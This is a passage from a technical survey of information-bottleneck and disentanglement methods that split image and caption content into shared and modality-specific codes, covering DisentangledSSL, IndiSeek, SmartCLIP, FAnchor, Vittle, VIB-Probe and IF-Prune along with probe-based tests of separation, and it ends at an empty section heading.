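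Suppose cones come in three equally common heights. Captions always call the tallest cones "tall", never the shortest, and the middle ones half the time. The picture and the word then share 0.67 bits of information. Each height gives the word a different probability, so a code must distinguish all three heights to keep the full 0.67 bits, and that code holds 1.58 bits about the picture.

| Code | Bits about the caption | Bits beyond the caption | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 |
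|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact height | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Highest or not | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact height scores best when β is small, but the coarser code scores higher by β = 0.5, so there is no single correct shared code.

According to the propositions in the DisentangledSSL paper, if a code with minimum necessary information exists, step 1 finds it for any β above 0. If none exists, and the best achievable trade-off follows a strictly concave curve, each β selects one point on that curve. Raising β then reduces the information the code keeps about both the caption and the image, so the choice of β depends on how much shared content the user is willing to give up for a cleaner code.

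The propositions for step 2 state that using S_Y in place of the whole caption changes nothing if S_Y has minimum necessary information. Otherwise, the substitution lowers the coverage term by at most the amount of shared information lost in step 1.

A perfect code exists if either input determines the other, or if the pairs fall into groups, such as dogs and cats, within which image and caption are independent. No perfect code exists if image and caption are related but any image can appear with any caption. This is probably the usual case in datasets collected from the web, where a wrong caption can appear with almost any picture.

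### What training computes

The propositions are about exact information quantities, and DisentangledSSL replaces all four with losses that a network can minimise:

| Quantity | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Shared information, I(S_X;Y) | InfoNCE between image and caption codes |
| Excess in the shared code, I(S_X;X\|Y) | A reward for high similarity between the codes of a matching pair |
| Coverage, I(U, S_Y; X) | InfoNCE between two altered copies of the same example |
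| Overlap, I(U; S_X) | Orthogonality loss |

The step 1 loss is the one Almudévar and colleagues arrived at using their squared distance. The two replacements in step 2 follow the theory less closely.

For coverage, training makes two randomly altered copies of each image and caption, for instance by cropping the image. It joins each copy's image-only code to the matching caption's shared code, and the InfoNCE loss trains the model to match the two joined vectors within a batch. This rewards only content that the alterations preserve. If they change colours, the loss doesn't encourage the image-only code to record colour, even when no caption mentions it. When captions are detailed enough to single out their images within a batch, their shared codes can also keep the loss low without much information from the image-only code.

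The orthogonality loss treats each coordinate of a code as a vector with one entry per example in the batch. It computes the cosine similarity between every coordinate of U and every coordinate of S_X, and penalises the overall size of these similarities. Coordinates with zero similarity can still be dependent, so λ controls a weaker penalty than one on the overlap in the objective.

### Synthetic pairs

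Wang, Gupta and colleagues first tested the method on data whose factors they knew. They generated 90,000 pairs of 100-dimensional vectors from three sets of random factors, one shared by both vectors and one specific to each. They added noise and randomly deleted values, which made minimum necessary information unattainable. They then used linear probes to predict labels derived from each set of factors.

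At low β, the shared codes contained both shared and modality-specific factors. As β rose, accuracy on all the labels fell together, as the theory predicts for the hard case. At very high β, nearly all inputs received the same code, and DMVAE, an older method that also reconstructs its inputs, did better. The modality-specific codes separated the factors better than those of every other method tested, including JointOpt.

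The effect of the penalty is clearest in a further experiment, where 15 of the 100 input dimensions were exact copies of shared factors and 85 mixed shared and specific ones. At low β, the encoder's first layer weighted the copies about 20 times as heavily as the mixed dimensions. The ratio rose to nearly 80 at a β of about 10, then fell to 1 when the codes collapsed. Within a usable range of β, the penalty therefore steers the encoder towards dimensions that contain only shared content.

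### Benchmarks and drug screens

The tests on real data used five datasets from MultiBench, a collection of multimodal prediction tasks. Four combine video with text. The task in MOSEI and MOSI is to predict the sentiment of a video clip, in UR-FUNNY whether a speaker is being humorous, and in MUSTARD whether a line from a television show is sarcastic. The fifth, MIMIC, combines hourly records of intensive-care patients with tabular data such as age, and the task is to predict whether a patient has a diagnosis in a particular group. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned codes, with the standard deviation over three runs.

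| Dataset | DisentangledSSL, % | Best other method, % |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | 77.45 ± 0.06 | 76.87 ± 0.45 (CLIP) |
| MOSI | 65.16 ± 0.81 | 65.02 ± 1.96 (JointOpt) |
| UR-FUNNY | 64.24 ± 1.54 | 63.58 ± 1.45 (JointOpt) |
| MUSTARD | 61.60 ± 2.61 | 58.21 ± 2.21 (FOCAL) |
| MIMIC | 66.44 ± 0.31 | 66.11 ± 0.64 (JointOpt) |

DisentangledSSL leads on all five datasets, but with three runs each, none of its leads would be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. Its largest lead is on MUSTARD, over FOCAL, which also learns separate codes. MUSTARD has only 690 clips, so if a fifth were held out for testing, the lead would be about five clips.

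For each method, the table shows the best result from the shared codes, the specific codes or the two combined. On MUSTARD, the specific codes alone reached 61.60%, but adding the shared codes lowered this to 56.52%, about the same as CLIP's 56.04%. This fits the idea that sarcasm depends on information that the words and the face don't share. On MOSI, the shared codes did better, reaching 65.16%, while the specific codes reached 51.70%, close to chance.

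These differences between codes are more informative than the small leads, but the overlap penalty may not have caused them. Setting the penalty's weight, λ, to 0 changed the accuracy of the combined codes by less than 0.3 points on every dataset, and the chosen λ was only 0.001.

The drug screens give better evidence for the bottleneck itself. The two modalities are a drug's molecular structure and its measured effect on cells, and the task is to find the drug that caused a given effect. On RXRX19a, which records the effects as features of cell images, the right drug was among the top 30 candidates in 20.2% of searches with β = 0 and 22.8% with a tuned β. On LINCS, which records gene activity, the figure rose from 29.7% to 30.8%. Only β differed, and the gain on RXRX19a was several times the spread between runs, so it is fairly good evidence that the penalty helped.

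To measure separation, Wang, Gupta and colleagues trained small decoders to reconstruct the input from each code and from both together. They call the improvement from combining the codes the reconstruction gain, and measure it in R², the share of variance that the decoder reproduces. On RXRX19a, the gain was 0.153 for molecules and 0.591 for cell effects, compared with 0.130 and 0.547 for the best other methods. On LINCS, the leads were only 0.004. A high gain means that the codes complement each other, but not that each holds the right content, because the gain would be the same if the shared and specific codes swapped contents.

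None of these experiments pairs images with captions, although the paper describes the MultiBench tasks as vision-language prediction. A transcript of speech in a video is not a description of the picture, so the results apply to captioned photographs only by analogy.

### What contrastive learning can recover in theory

The theory is more informative about captions than those experiments, but only for the shared part. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) assumes that hidden continuous factors generate each image-text pair. Content factors are identical in both modalities, style factors appear in both but may differ, and each modality also has factors of its own, such as background noise. One smooth, invertible function maps the factors to an image, and another maps them to text.

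Under these assumptions, they prove that contrastive learning can recover the content as a block, meaning that the learned code is an invertible function of all the content factors together and depends on nothing else. The code may mix the shared factors in any reversible way, so it need not have one coordinate for the object and another for its colour.

Invertibility is a strong assumption for captions because it requires that the exact content be recoverable from the text alone. This is impossible when "tall" covers several heights and writers use it inconsistently. The theorem therefore applies when the shared content matches exactly in the image and caption, which is also the easy case for DisentangledSSL.

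The theorem need not conflict with the experiments in which contrastive codes kept up to 77.1% of a factor that the second input lacked, because the proof concerns an idealised loss. InfoNCE approaches this loss with unlimited wrong captions, a temperature of 1 and squared distance as the measure of similarity. At the minimum of the loss, matching codes are identical, which is impossible if one of them records the background. CLIP-like training uses far lower temperatures and stops well short of this minimum. The definition of recovery also assumes that the code has exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors, and nobody knows that number for photographs. The theorem shows that the aim is achievable in principle, but not that any trained model achieves it.

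### IndiSeek and the other modality's code

DisentangledSSL penalises overlap between the image-only code and the image's own shared code. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. The image's shared code comes from the image, so it may have picked up the background by mistake. Penalising overlap with it would then push the background out of the image-only code as well. The caption's shared code can't cause this problem, since anything it reveals about the image is shared by definition. IndiSeek therefore minimises

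I(U; S_Y) − λ I(U, S_X; X).

Suppose that, in the toy world, the image's shared code has leaked, so it contains the background as well as the object. Under DisentangledSSL's objective, an image-only code that contains the background scores 2 − λ and an empty one scores 1, so the empty code scores higher whenever λ is above 1. IndiSeek removes this penalty on the background. But it also uses the image's shared code in the coverage term, and the leaky code already covers the whole image, so the background code and the empty code tie. Using the caption's code in both terms would make the background code score one bit higher than the empty one.

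IndiSeek also changes how training estimates the two terms. For coverage, a decoder reconstructs the input from U and S_X, which requires no altered copies. For overlap, IndiSeek uses CLUB, an upper bound on mutual information that compares how well the caption's code predicts U in true pairs and in shuffled pairs. The bound is valid if the predicted distribution is the true one, but IndiSeek fits a Gaussian, so in practice it is an estimate.

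In one simulation, two of six input numbers determined the shared code. DisentangledSSL's specific code also depended on those two, while IndiSeek's depended only on the other four. In a harder version, two of those four were functions of the shared pair, and IndiSeek's specific code depended on these redundant numbers much less than the other methods' codes did.

Gui and colleagues also reran DisentangledSSL on MultiBench, without altered copies for any method. It was roughly level with CLIP on the four video datasets and 0.9 points ahead on MIMIC. IndiSeek led on all five datasets, with 70.0% on MOSI and 63.8% on UR-FUNNY, compared with 67.5% and 58.1% for DisentangledSSL. The rerun does not quite test the published method, because the formula that Gui and colleagues give replaces the orthogonality loss with the average inner product of the two codes. A specific code pointing in exactly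 the opposite direction to the shared one would minimise this loss, even though it would carry exactly the same information.

By the definition used here, step 1 of DisentangledSSL is an information bottleneck, but its step 2 and all of IndiSeek are not. Step 2 of both methods rewards information about the input instead of penalising it. IndiSeek's shared codes come from ordinary CLIP training, with no penalty on excess content.

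### SmartCLIP and what one caption leaves out

Captions of the same photograph often mention different things. One may describe a teddy bear holding a pen and another the same bear on a chair. Training the image code to match both captions pushes it to drop the pen and the chair, since neither appears in both. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by hiding whatever a caption doesn't mention when comparing the image code with that caption, instead of removing it from the code.

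SmartCLIP adds a small network that takes the caption as input and outputs a binary mask with one entry for each coordinate of the image code. Training multiplies the image code by the mask before comparing it with the caption, and a penalty on the number of ones keeps the mask sparse. To compare an image with a wrong caption from the batch, training uses that caption's own mask. When Xie and colleagues used ordinary contrastive training instead, performance dropped sharply, which they attribute to the mask revealing the correct match.

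Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective recovers, as a block, the concepts that any one caption mentions, as well as the union and intersection of the concepts in several captions. It can therefore isolate "bear" from the captions "bear and pen" and "bear and chair", even if no caption mentions the bear alone. The proof requires every combination of concept values to occur with every mask, and they acknowledge that this can fail when some images have few captions. More captions per image seem to help. Raising the number from one to five improved recall on Flickr30K by two to three points, although one of the two long-caption recall scores fell by about as much.

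After fine-tuning on about a million images with long captions, the ViT-B/16 version ranked the right COCO caption first for 61.9% of images, compared with 51.8% for the original CLIP and 57.6% for Long-CLIP, an earlier method for long captions. The larger ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.3% to 72.5%, which Xie and colleagues attribute to ImageNet's one-word class names.

SmartCLIP has no image-only code. Content that some captions mention stays in the full image code, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for content that no caption mentions, such as lighting. SmartCLIP also isn't an information bottleneck, because its penalty counts the coordinates that the mask leaves open, and a single real-valued coordinate can carry a lot of information. The evidence that it separates concepts consists of retrieval scores and heat maps, and Xie and colleagues did not probe the masked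 codes for concepts that the mask should have removed.

### Anchors and residuals

The most direct evidence on images with captions comes from Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues' *Aligned, yet distinct* (November 2026). They introduced FAnchor, which leaves the image and text encoders unchanged and trains small networks to split their embeddings into shared and private parts. They also ran DisentangledSSL, JointOpt and RePercENT on the same data.

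FAnchor averages the shared codes of image and caption and rescales the result to length 1, which gives an anchor a. For one pair in a batch, the loss on the shared codes is

−(S_X·a + S_Y·a)/(2τ) + λ log Σⱼ exp(a·aⱼ/τ),

where j runs over all the anchors in the batch. The left-hand part pulls both codes towards their anchor, and the right-hand part spreads the anchors apart. This λ sets the weight on spreading, so lowering it shifts the balance towards agreement, much as raising β does in DisentangledSSL. In the experiments, higher values of λ put more modality-specific content into the shared codes. But the loss has no term for information about the input, so FAnchor is not a bottleneck, even though λ has a similar effect.

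For the private part, one decoder reconstructs the original embedding from the anchor alone, and a second decoder adds a correction based on the private code. The reconstruction error is not used to update the shared codes during training. When Vo and colleagues removed that restriction, a probe's accuracy at predicting image-only shape from a 16-dimensional shared image code rose from 32.4% to 80.8%.

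Their formal guarantee extends the result of Daunhawer and colleagues to any number of modalities, under similar assumptions and again for an idealised loss. It covers only the shared codes. The reconstruction loss does not prevent a private code from repeating shared content, because in the toy world a private code containing the whole image would reconstruct the embedding as well as one containing only the background.

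Vo and colleagues tested this on Clevr-4, a set of synthetic images whose objects all share one shape, colour and texture, and wrote captions from a template. They turned the images grey to make colour text-only, and left shape out of the captions to make shape image-only. They then probed each code for each attribute. Each attribute has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

With grey images and 64-dimensional codes, a probe could read the shared texture from the private text code with over 90% accuracy for every earlier method, but at most 46% for FAnchor. When the captions left out shape, the probe could read it from FAnchor's shared image code with 43.7% accuracy. Replacing the anchor loss with CLIP's InfoNCE raised that to 90.6%. FAnchor leaks much less, but still far more than the guarantee for the ideal loss would suggest. Leakage generally grew with the size of the codes. When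 only texture was shared, every method's shared text code contained the text-only colour if the codes had 16 or more dimensions.

A second test used COCO photographs and RoCOCO, which adds altered captions to the search. In the version shown here, each altered caption has one word replaced at random.

| Method | Recall on COCO, % | Recall with altered captions, % | Altered caption ranked first, % |
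|---|---|---|---|
| FAnchor | 50.7 | 46.3 | 9.5 |
| DisentangledSSL | 48.0 | 41.4 | 15.6 |
| RePercENT | 34.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| CLIP, unchanged | 50.1 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned output layers | 58.6 | 44.3 | 30.1 |

FAnchor and DisentangledSSL rank altered captions first much less often than CLIP does, but their ordinary recall is eight to eleven points lower than that of fine-tuned CLIP. The anchor loss accounts for most of FAnchor's improvement, since the same networks trained with InfoNCE ranked an altered caption first 30.1% of the time.

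DisentangledSSL's robustness is harder to attribute to its bottleneck. The comparison used β = 0.01, the lowest value Vo and colleagues tried. At a temperature of 0.07, this raises the weight on a matching pair from 14.29 to 14.30, so the penalty was almost absent. The Clevr-4 experiment used the same setting, so the leakage there is weak evidence of what a stronger bottleneck would do.

The private codes are still the least tested part of all these methods. Vo and colleagues note that typical real-world tasks depend largely on shared content, which makes it hard to isolate what the private codes contribute. They suggest that generating images or text would be a better test, because realistic output needs details that the other modality doesn't supply.

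## Adding a bottleneck to a model that writes answers

Models that write answers mix image and text inside their language model, so the vector at a text token soon carries information about the picture. A bottleneck on the text tokens therefore compresses visual content too. Researchers have added bottlenecks to these models to reduce hallucination (here, describing things the image doesn't show), to make answers more robust to damaged input, and to save computation. None of these methods was designed to separate visual from textual content, though one treats image and text tokens differently.

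### How image content reaches the text tokens

Attention is the only operation in these language models that moves information between tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* to trace how LLaVA, a family of open models built much like Gemma 3, answers questions about photographs. The image tokens come first in the prompt, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so information can flow from the image to the question but not back. They blocked attention from the question to the image in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

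In a 40-layer LLaVA model, blocking the first few layers cut this probability by about 60% on average. Blocking around layer 10 cut it by about 21% for four of the six types of question. The early drop came mainly from patches outside the relevant objects, and the later drop came mainly from patches showing those objects. Stopping the last position, where the answer appears, from attending directly to the image made little difference for most questions. Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%, so the question's tokens must already have held much of the visual information needed for the answer.

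*What's in the Image?* (2024) reports a similar result for descriptions. A model could still name the main objects in a picture when its generated tokens could not access the image tokens, but its responses broke down when the prompt's text tokens could not access the image tokens. In the toy world, the vector for "animal" in the question "Which animal is this?" may hold the object bit, even though the prompt contains neither "dog" nor "cat".

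Models differ in when they draw on the image. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, does so mainly in its last few. When they replaced the image vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4, the output hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same swap on text). This comparison exaggerates the difference between image and text, because the text swap also overwrites the position that produces the answer. Their attention figures are averages per token, which understate the total attention that the 1,024 image tokens receive.

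Image and text vectors can also remain distinguishable when their content is mixed. *Through the LENS* (2026) grouped internal vectors into local clusters and counted a cluster as mixed if neither images nor text supplied at least 80% of its vectors. In LLaVA, the share of mixed clusters rose from zero at layer 8 to 5.7% at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, it fell from 5.7% at layer 9 to 1.5% at layer 27. The separation also depends on how the image enters the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image tokens in the prompt moved towards the text vectors from layer to layer, while image features injected separately at each layer stayed apart from them. A text token's vector can thus lie among other text vectors and still contain information from the image, so its position shows which input the token came from but not the source of its content.

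### A bottleneck at the connector

The projector between the vision encoder and the language model is the last place where the vectors hold only image content. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck there and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The method, AdaVIB, turns each visual token into a mean and a noise level. During training, the language model has to write the correct description from noisy tokens, while a KL penalty limits the information they carry. At test time, the language model receives the means.

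AdaVIB varies the penalty's weight between images. It compares the average visual token with every word vector in the language model's vocabulary and turns the similarities into probabilities. It then multiplies β by −ln h, where h is the entropy of these probabilities divided by its maximum. If the token resembles many words about equally and h is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.11. If it strongly resembles a few words and h is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.3.

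AdaVIB cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8% to 18.4% on 5,000 COCO images. Most of that improvement came from the extra training, since fine-tuning the projector without a bottleneck reached 26.7%. Adding dropout, a simpler kind of noise that randomly zeroes some values, lowered this to 22.7%. AdaVIB's advantage over dropout was about four points on LLaVA-1.5 and about two on MiniGPT-4, an older model. A fixed β gave 19.2% on LLaVA-1.5, so varying β contributed less than one point.

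Bai and colleagues attribute hallucination to overconfidence in irrelevant visual features, which they identify with visual tokens that strongly resemble a few words. Most hallucinated captions from the ordinary fine-tuned model had a maximum similarity above 0.9, but the analysis left out accurate captions, so it doesn't show that their similarities were lower. The bottleneck also raised the entropy of the similarities, which could be a side effect of the penalty. If the prior is centred on zero, the penalty shrinks the visual tokens, and shorter vectors automatically give more even probabilities.

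AdaVIB's codes contain no text, because the prompt's text never passes through the projector. But the training target comes from text, so at best the bottleneck separates visual content that helps to write descriptions from visual content that doesn't. Bai and colleagues did not probe the tokens to find out which visual features the tokens had lost.

### Vittle, a bottleneck inside the language model

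*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Vittle, which inserts a bottleneck after layer 24 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, when earlier layers have already combined image and text information. Vittle trains the bottleneck together with the language model and the projector. One small network processes the vectors at image positions, and another processes those at text positions. Each outputs a mean and a variance for every token, which define the distribution of that token's code (its posterior). The image and text codes also have separate priors, either fixed standard Gaussians or Gaussians with learned means and variances.

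With subscripts v for the image and t for the text, training maximises

E log q(y|z) − β [ KL( p(z_v|x_v) ‖ r(z_v) ) + KL( p(z_t|x_v, x_t) ‖ r(z_t) ) ],

where y is the desired answer. The first posterior depends only on the image because image tokens can't attend to the question. The second depends on both inputs. The text penalty therefore limits visual content too, and having two networks doesn't give the model one visual code and one textual code.

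Averaged over the data, the two KL terms add up to an upper bound on I(Z;X), the information that all the codes together hold about the image and question. In the toy world, suppose an image token holds the object and a question token holds a copy of it. Together they hold one bit about the image, but even with ideal priors the bound is two bits, because each term counts the object. Training can lower the penalty by keeping the object in only one token. The penalty falls by the same amount whichever token keeps it, so the objective doesn't favor keeping visual content at image positions.

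A more serious problem is that half of the original vector bypasses the bottleneck. The later layers receive

ẑ = ½z + ½z̃,

where z is the original vector and z̃ is a random sample from its posterior. The KL terms limit only what z̃ contains. Suppose that one coordinate of z is +10 for a beach and −10 for a forest, and that the bottleneck outputs pure standard Gaussian noise. With the fixed prior, the penalty is then zero. Yet the later layers receive +5 or −5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, from which they can easily read the background. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the vectors that the model actually uses.

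Oh and colleagues mix in the original vector because training failed to converge when the sample's share was 0.75 or more. Training also failed when they put the bottleneck in the earlier layers they tried. They suggest that a model struggles to write a valid answer from heavily compressed vectors alone.

The tests cover 45 datasets, but 38 of them are versions of either POPE or LB-COCO. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and nine copies have altered images. LB-COCO has 90 image–question pairs with free-form answers, and 27 copies have altered images, text or both. For LB-COCO, GPT-4o rates each answer relative to a reference answer. The table gives the score after ordinary training, then the score with Vittle and a fixed prior. Unlike LLaVA, Prism uses two vision encoders and a single stage of training.

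| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Prism-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, original | 86.98 / 87.81 | 87.14 / 87.32 | 87.54 / 88.11 |
| POPE, altered images | 84.12 / 84.99 | 84.02 / 84.65 | 85.29 / 85.52 |
| LB-COCO, original | 77.8 / 76.1 | 76.9 / 76.8 | 79.4 / 79.0 |
| LB-COCO, altered images | 73.4 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 74.2 | 75.3 / 76.2 |
| LB-COCO, altered text | 72.2 / 74.1 | 73.8 / 73.9 | 71.9 / 75.4 |
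| LB-COCO, both altered | 62.3 / 64.4 | 64.6 / 65.3 | 53.8 / 63.2 |

Vittle improved every average on altered inputs, though usually by two points or less. The exception was Prism, which gained 9.4 points on questions translated into Arabic, Greek or Hindi and paired with blurred, frosted or noisy images. On the original LB-COCO questions, Vittle lowered all three scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 1.7 points, about twice what it gained on altered images. With only 90 questions, gains and losses of this size are uncertain.

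The version with a learned prior lost 1.1 points on the original questions but raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 51.6 to 54.6 on LB-Wild, a set of 60 unusual questions from real users. The average over four general benchmarks hardly changed, going from 50.9 to 51.1. Vittle lengthened training by about 20% and barely changed the time needed to answer.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Oh and colleagues tried five values of β, but not zero. Testing a model with the same added layers and noise but no KL term would show whether limiting information matters.

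The Vittle paper argues that its compressed vectors keep what the response needs and overfit less to features specific to one modality. As evidence, it reports that the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's internal representations of original and altered inputs fell from 0.068 to 0.047. This supports the claim that Vittle makes the model less sensitive to the alterations, but it doesn't show what information the vectors kept, since encoding every input identically would bring the divergence to zero. The analysis also didn't test for visual content at text positions, which it would have to do to support the claim about modality-specific features.

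### VIB-Probe, a detector for hallucination

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vision-language model unchanged and trains a separate classifier on its internal activity. The method collects the outputs of all the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. A small network compresses the heads' outputs at one token into a 256-dimensional Gaussian code, and a linear classifier uses the code to predict whether the text is hallucinated. Training uses the usual bottleneck loss, with a standard Gaussian as the prior.

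Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the detector on four models. The scores below are average areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a random hallucinated example receives a higher risk score than a random accurate one. Guessing gives 50%. DHCP is a detector that uses attention patterns, and the last column gives results for a classifier that reads only the last layer's hidden state.

| Benchmark | VIB-Probe, % | DHCP, % | Last hidden state, % |
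|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 95.92 | 95.10 | 93.92 |
| AMBER | 84.46 | 83.70 | 74.94 |
| M-HalDetect | 86.71 | 84.76 | 78.42 |
| COCO captions | 74.95 | 72.98 | 71.83 |

The lead over DHCP is under one point on the two yes-or-no benchmarks, POPE and AMBER, and about two points on the two sets of longer descriptions. The test is also easier than catching a model's own mistakes as it makes them. For POPE and AMBER, the researchers supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the detector had to tell them apart. For the COCO test, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the captions.

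Removing the KL term hurt detection much more than switching to DHCP did. On M-HalDetect, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, fell from 82.35% to 71.91% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 80.79% to 67.34% for Qwen2.5-VL. This is good evidence that the penalty helps the detector, probably because a network with so many inputs easily overfits a few thousand labelled responses. The experiment doesn't show whether another regulariser, such as dropout, would work as well.

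Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the code as isolating hallucination signals from irrelevant noise. The detector's accuracy supports the claim that the code contains those signals, but they didn't probe it for other content. Even a perfect detector would not separate visual from textual content, because whether the sentence "there is a dog" is a hallucination depends on both the sentence and the picture. This makes the label a clear case of synergy.

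The same detector also guides changes to the model's output. At each token, the procedure is:

1. Compute the detector's risk score s, and accept the token if s is below a threshold.
2. Otherwise, calculate the gradient g of s with respect to each head's output o.
3. Select the 5% of heads with the largest |g·o|, about 51 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
4. Multiply the output of each selected head by 1 − λ max(0, g·o), with λ = 0.001.
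5. Run the step again and generate a new token.

The intervention shrinks a head's output only if that head raises the risk score. With this λ, a g·o value of 10 would reduce the output by just 1%, so the strength of the intervention depends heavily on the size of g·o.

On 500 COCO images, VIB-Probe reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 59.3% to 44.9%. PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, reduced it to 46.7%. VIB-Probe's lead of nine captions is well within sampling error. On POPE, PAI was slightly more accurate, at 84.0% compared with 83.7%, and the unmodified model scored 82.6%. With LLaVA-1.6, VIB-Probe did better on both tests. Hallucinations appeared in 32.1% of its captions, compared with 35.3% for PAI, and its POPE accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 87.9%.

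Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that the selected heads have a strong causal influence on hallucination. But the gradient measures how each head affects the detector's score, and a detector can rely on a head that only reflects a mistake made elsewhere. The drop in hallucinations shows that the procedure as a whole helps, but attributing the drop to these particular heads would require a comparison that shrinks randomly chosen heads by the same amount.

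### IF-Prune, a bottleneck that selects image tokens

*IF-Prune* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bottleneck in a small model to shorten the input of a large one. The small model, which has one billion parameters, receives the question before the image, so that the image tokens' vectors can include information from the question. A small added network turns each image token's final vector into a Gaussian code. During training, the small model has to answer from these codes while a KL penalty pulls them towards a learned prior. When a user asks a question, the tokens whose codes lie furthest from the prior count as the most informative. The large model, InternVL2-26B, receives only the top 5% of the original image tokens and needs no retraining.

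The paper's main result is that the large model keeps 95% of its performance with 5% of its image tokens. That figure is the pruned model's total score on eight benchmarks divided by the full model's total. One benchmark, MME, has a much larger scale than the others and makes up 82% of the full model's total. Averaging the ratios for each benchmark instead gives 91.5% for IF-Prune and 88.8% for SGP, a rival method that ranks tokens by a small model's attention. This reduces IF-Prune's lead over SGP from six percentage points to under three.

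The loss in accuracy varies widely between tasks. On GQA, which has questions about everyday photographs, accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 63.5%. On ChartQA, where the answer may depend on a small number in a chart, it fell from 84.9% to 71.0%. Running both models took 61% as much computation as running the large model alone.

The supplement to *IF-Prune* (2026) applies the method to LLaVA-1.5 and keeps 64 of 576 image tokens. IF-Prune retained 96.8% of the full model's performance on average, compared with 94.0% for VisionZip, another pruning method. This lead comes from one benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, where the model pruned with IF-Prune scored 21% higher than the full model. On the other eight benchmarks, IF-Prune averaged 93.8% and VisionZip averaged 94.0%.

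Sun and colleagues claim that the scores identify the visual evidence relevant to a question, including context that SGP misses. Their example maps illustrate this, but the benchmark results are stronger evidence because the large model answers without the removed tokens. As with M2IB's masks, tokens that are enough for the answer need not be the ones the large model would use if it had them all. The scores also aren't purely visual, because the small model's image tokens contain information from the question. Selection works on whole tokens, so if a selected patch shows both the dog and the sand, the large model receives both.

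## Testing whether the codes are separate

Each code should hold the content that belongs in it and nothing else. To check this, researchers need data whose content they know. Nobody can list everything an ordinary photograph's caption leaves out, so the clearest tests use computer-rendered scenes with template captions.

### Factors with a known place

Daunhawer and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, Multimodal3DIdent, to check their theorem about recovering shared content. Each image shows one object under a coloured spotlight, and each caption describes the object.

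| Factor | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Object's shape (7 kinds) and position | Image and text |
| Object's colour | Image and text, but loosely matched |
| Object's rotation, spotlight position, background colour | Image only |
| Phrasing (5 types) | Text only |

Colour is loosely matched because the image has a continuous hue, while the caption uses the nearest name from one of three randomly chosen palettes, so the same hue can get different names. Each probe needs a label that fits its input, so *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) uses image probes to predict the hue and text probes to predict the colour name.

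With the factors listed, the test has five steps:

1. Record the value of every factor for every image–caption pair.
2. Freeze the encoders and compute the codes, keeping some pairs aside for testing.
3. For each combination of factor and code, train a probe and measure its accuracy on the test pairs.
4. Repeat step 3 with the factor's labels shuffled.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger probes.

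In the toy world of dogs, cats, beaches and forests, perfectly separate codes would give these accuracies:

| Factor | Shared code | Image-only code | Text-only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Background | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Phrasing | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The three scores of 100% are as necessary as the six of 50%, because a code that contains no information also leaks none. For example, in the Clevr-4 tests by Vo and colleagues, the shared codes of an older method, FactorCL, failed to capture the texture that the image and caption had in common.

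### Baselines

Chance accuracy is 50% in the toy world only because its values are equally common. When one value is much more common than the other, accuracy can be misleading. In *LatentVerse*, which presents a toolkit for analysing embeddings, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tried to predict pulmonary hypertension from embeddings of heart scans and electrocardiograms. Few patients had the condition, so every probe had a high accuracy whether or not it had learned anything. The area under the ROC curve was more informative, because guessing gives 50% on that measure however rare the condition is.

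Shuffling the labels breaks the link between code and factor, so any accuracy still above chance must come from the procedure, for instance from a small test set or from reporting the best of many probes. Shuffling can also expose a bad split between training and test data. COCO has several captions for each photograph, and if captions of one photograph end up in both sets, a large probe can identify the photograph and output the label it was trained on. Shuffling detects this only if all captions of a photograph get the same new label.

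Neither baseline is enough when the factors are related. In simulations with number vectors instead of images, Daunhawer and colleagues included "style" factors, which appear in both inputs but can differ between them. A probe could not predict style from the codes when style was independent of the shared content (R² of 0.00), but R² rose to 0.87 when the content influenced the style. This need not be a leak, because the content itself partly predicts the style. A fairer baseline is a probe that receives the true values of the shared factors, and only accuracy above that baseline counts as leakage.

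On Multimodal3DIdent, the codes from contrastive training contained shape and position, as they should, and very little about rotation, spotlight position or background colour. But a probe identified which of five types of phrasing a caption used 48% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the code, compared with about 20% by chance. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since their theorem assumes continuous factors. Real captions contain many discrete choices, so text-only content may be harder to keep out of a shared code than image-only content.

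### What a failed probe leaves open

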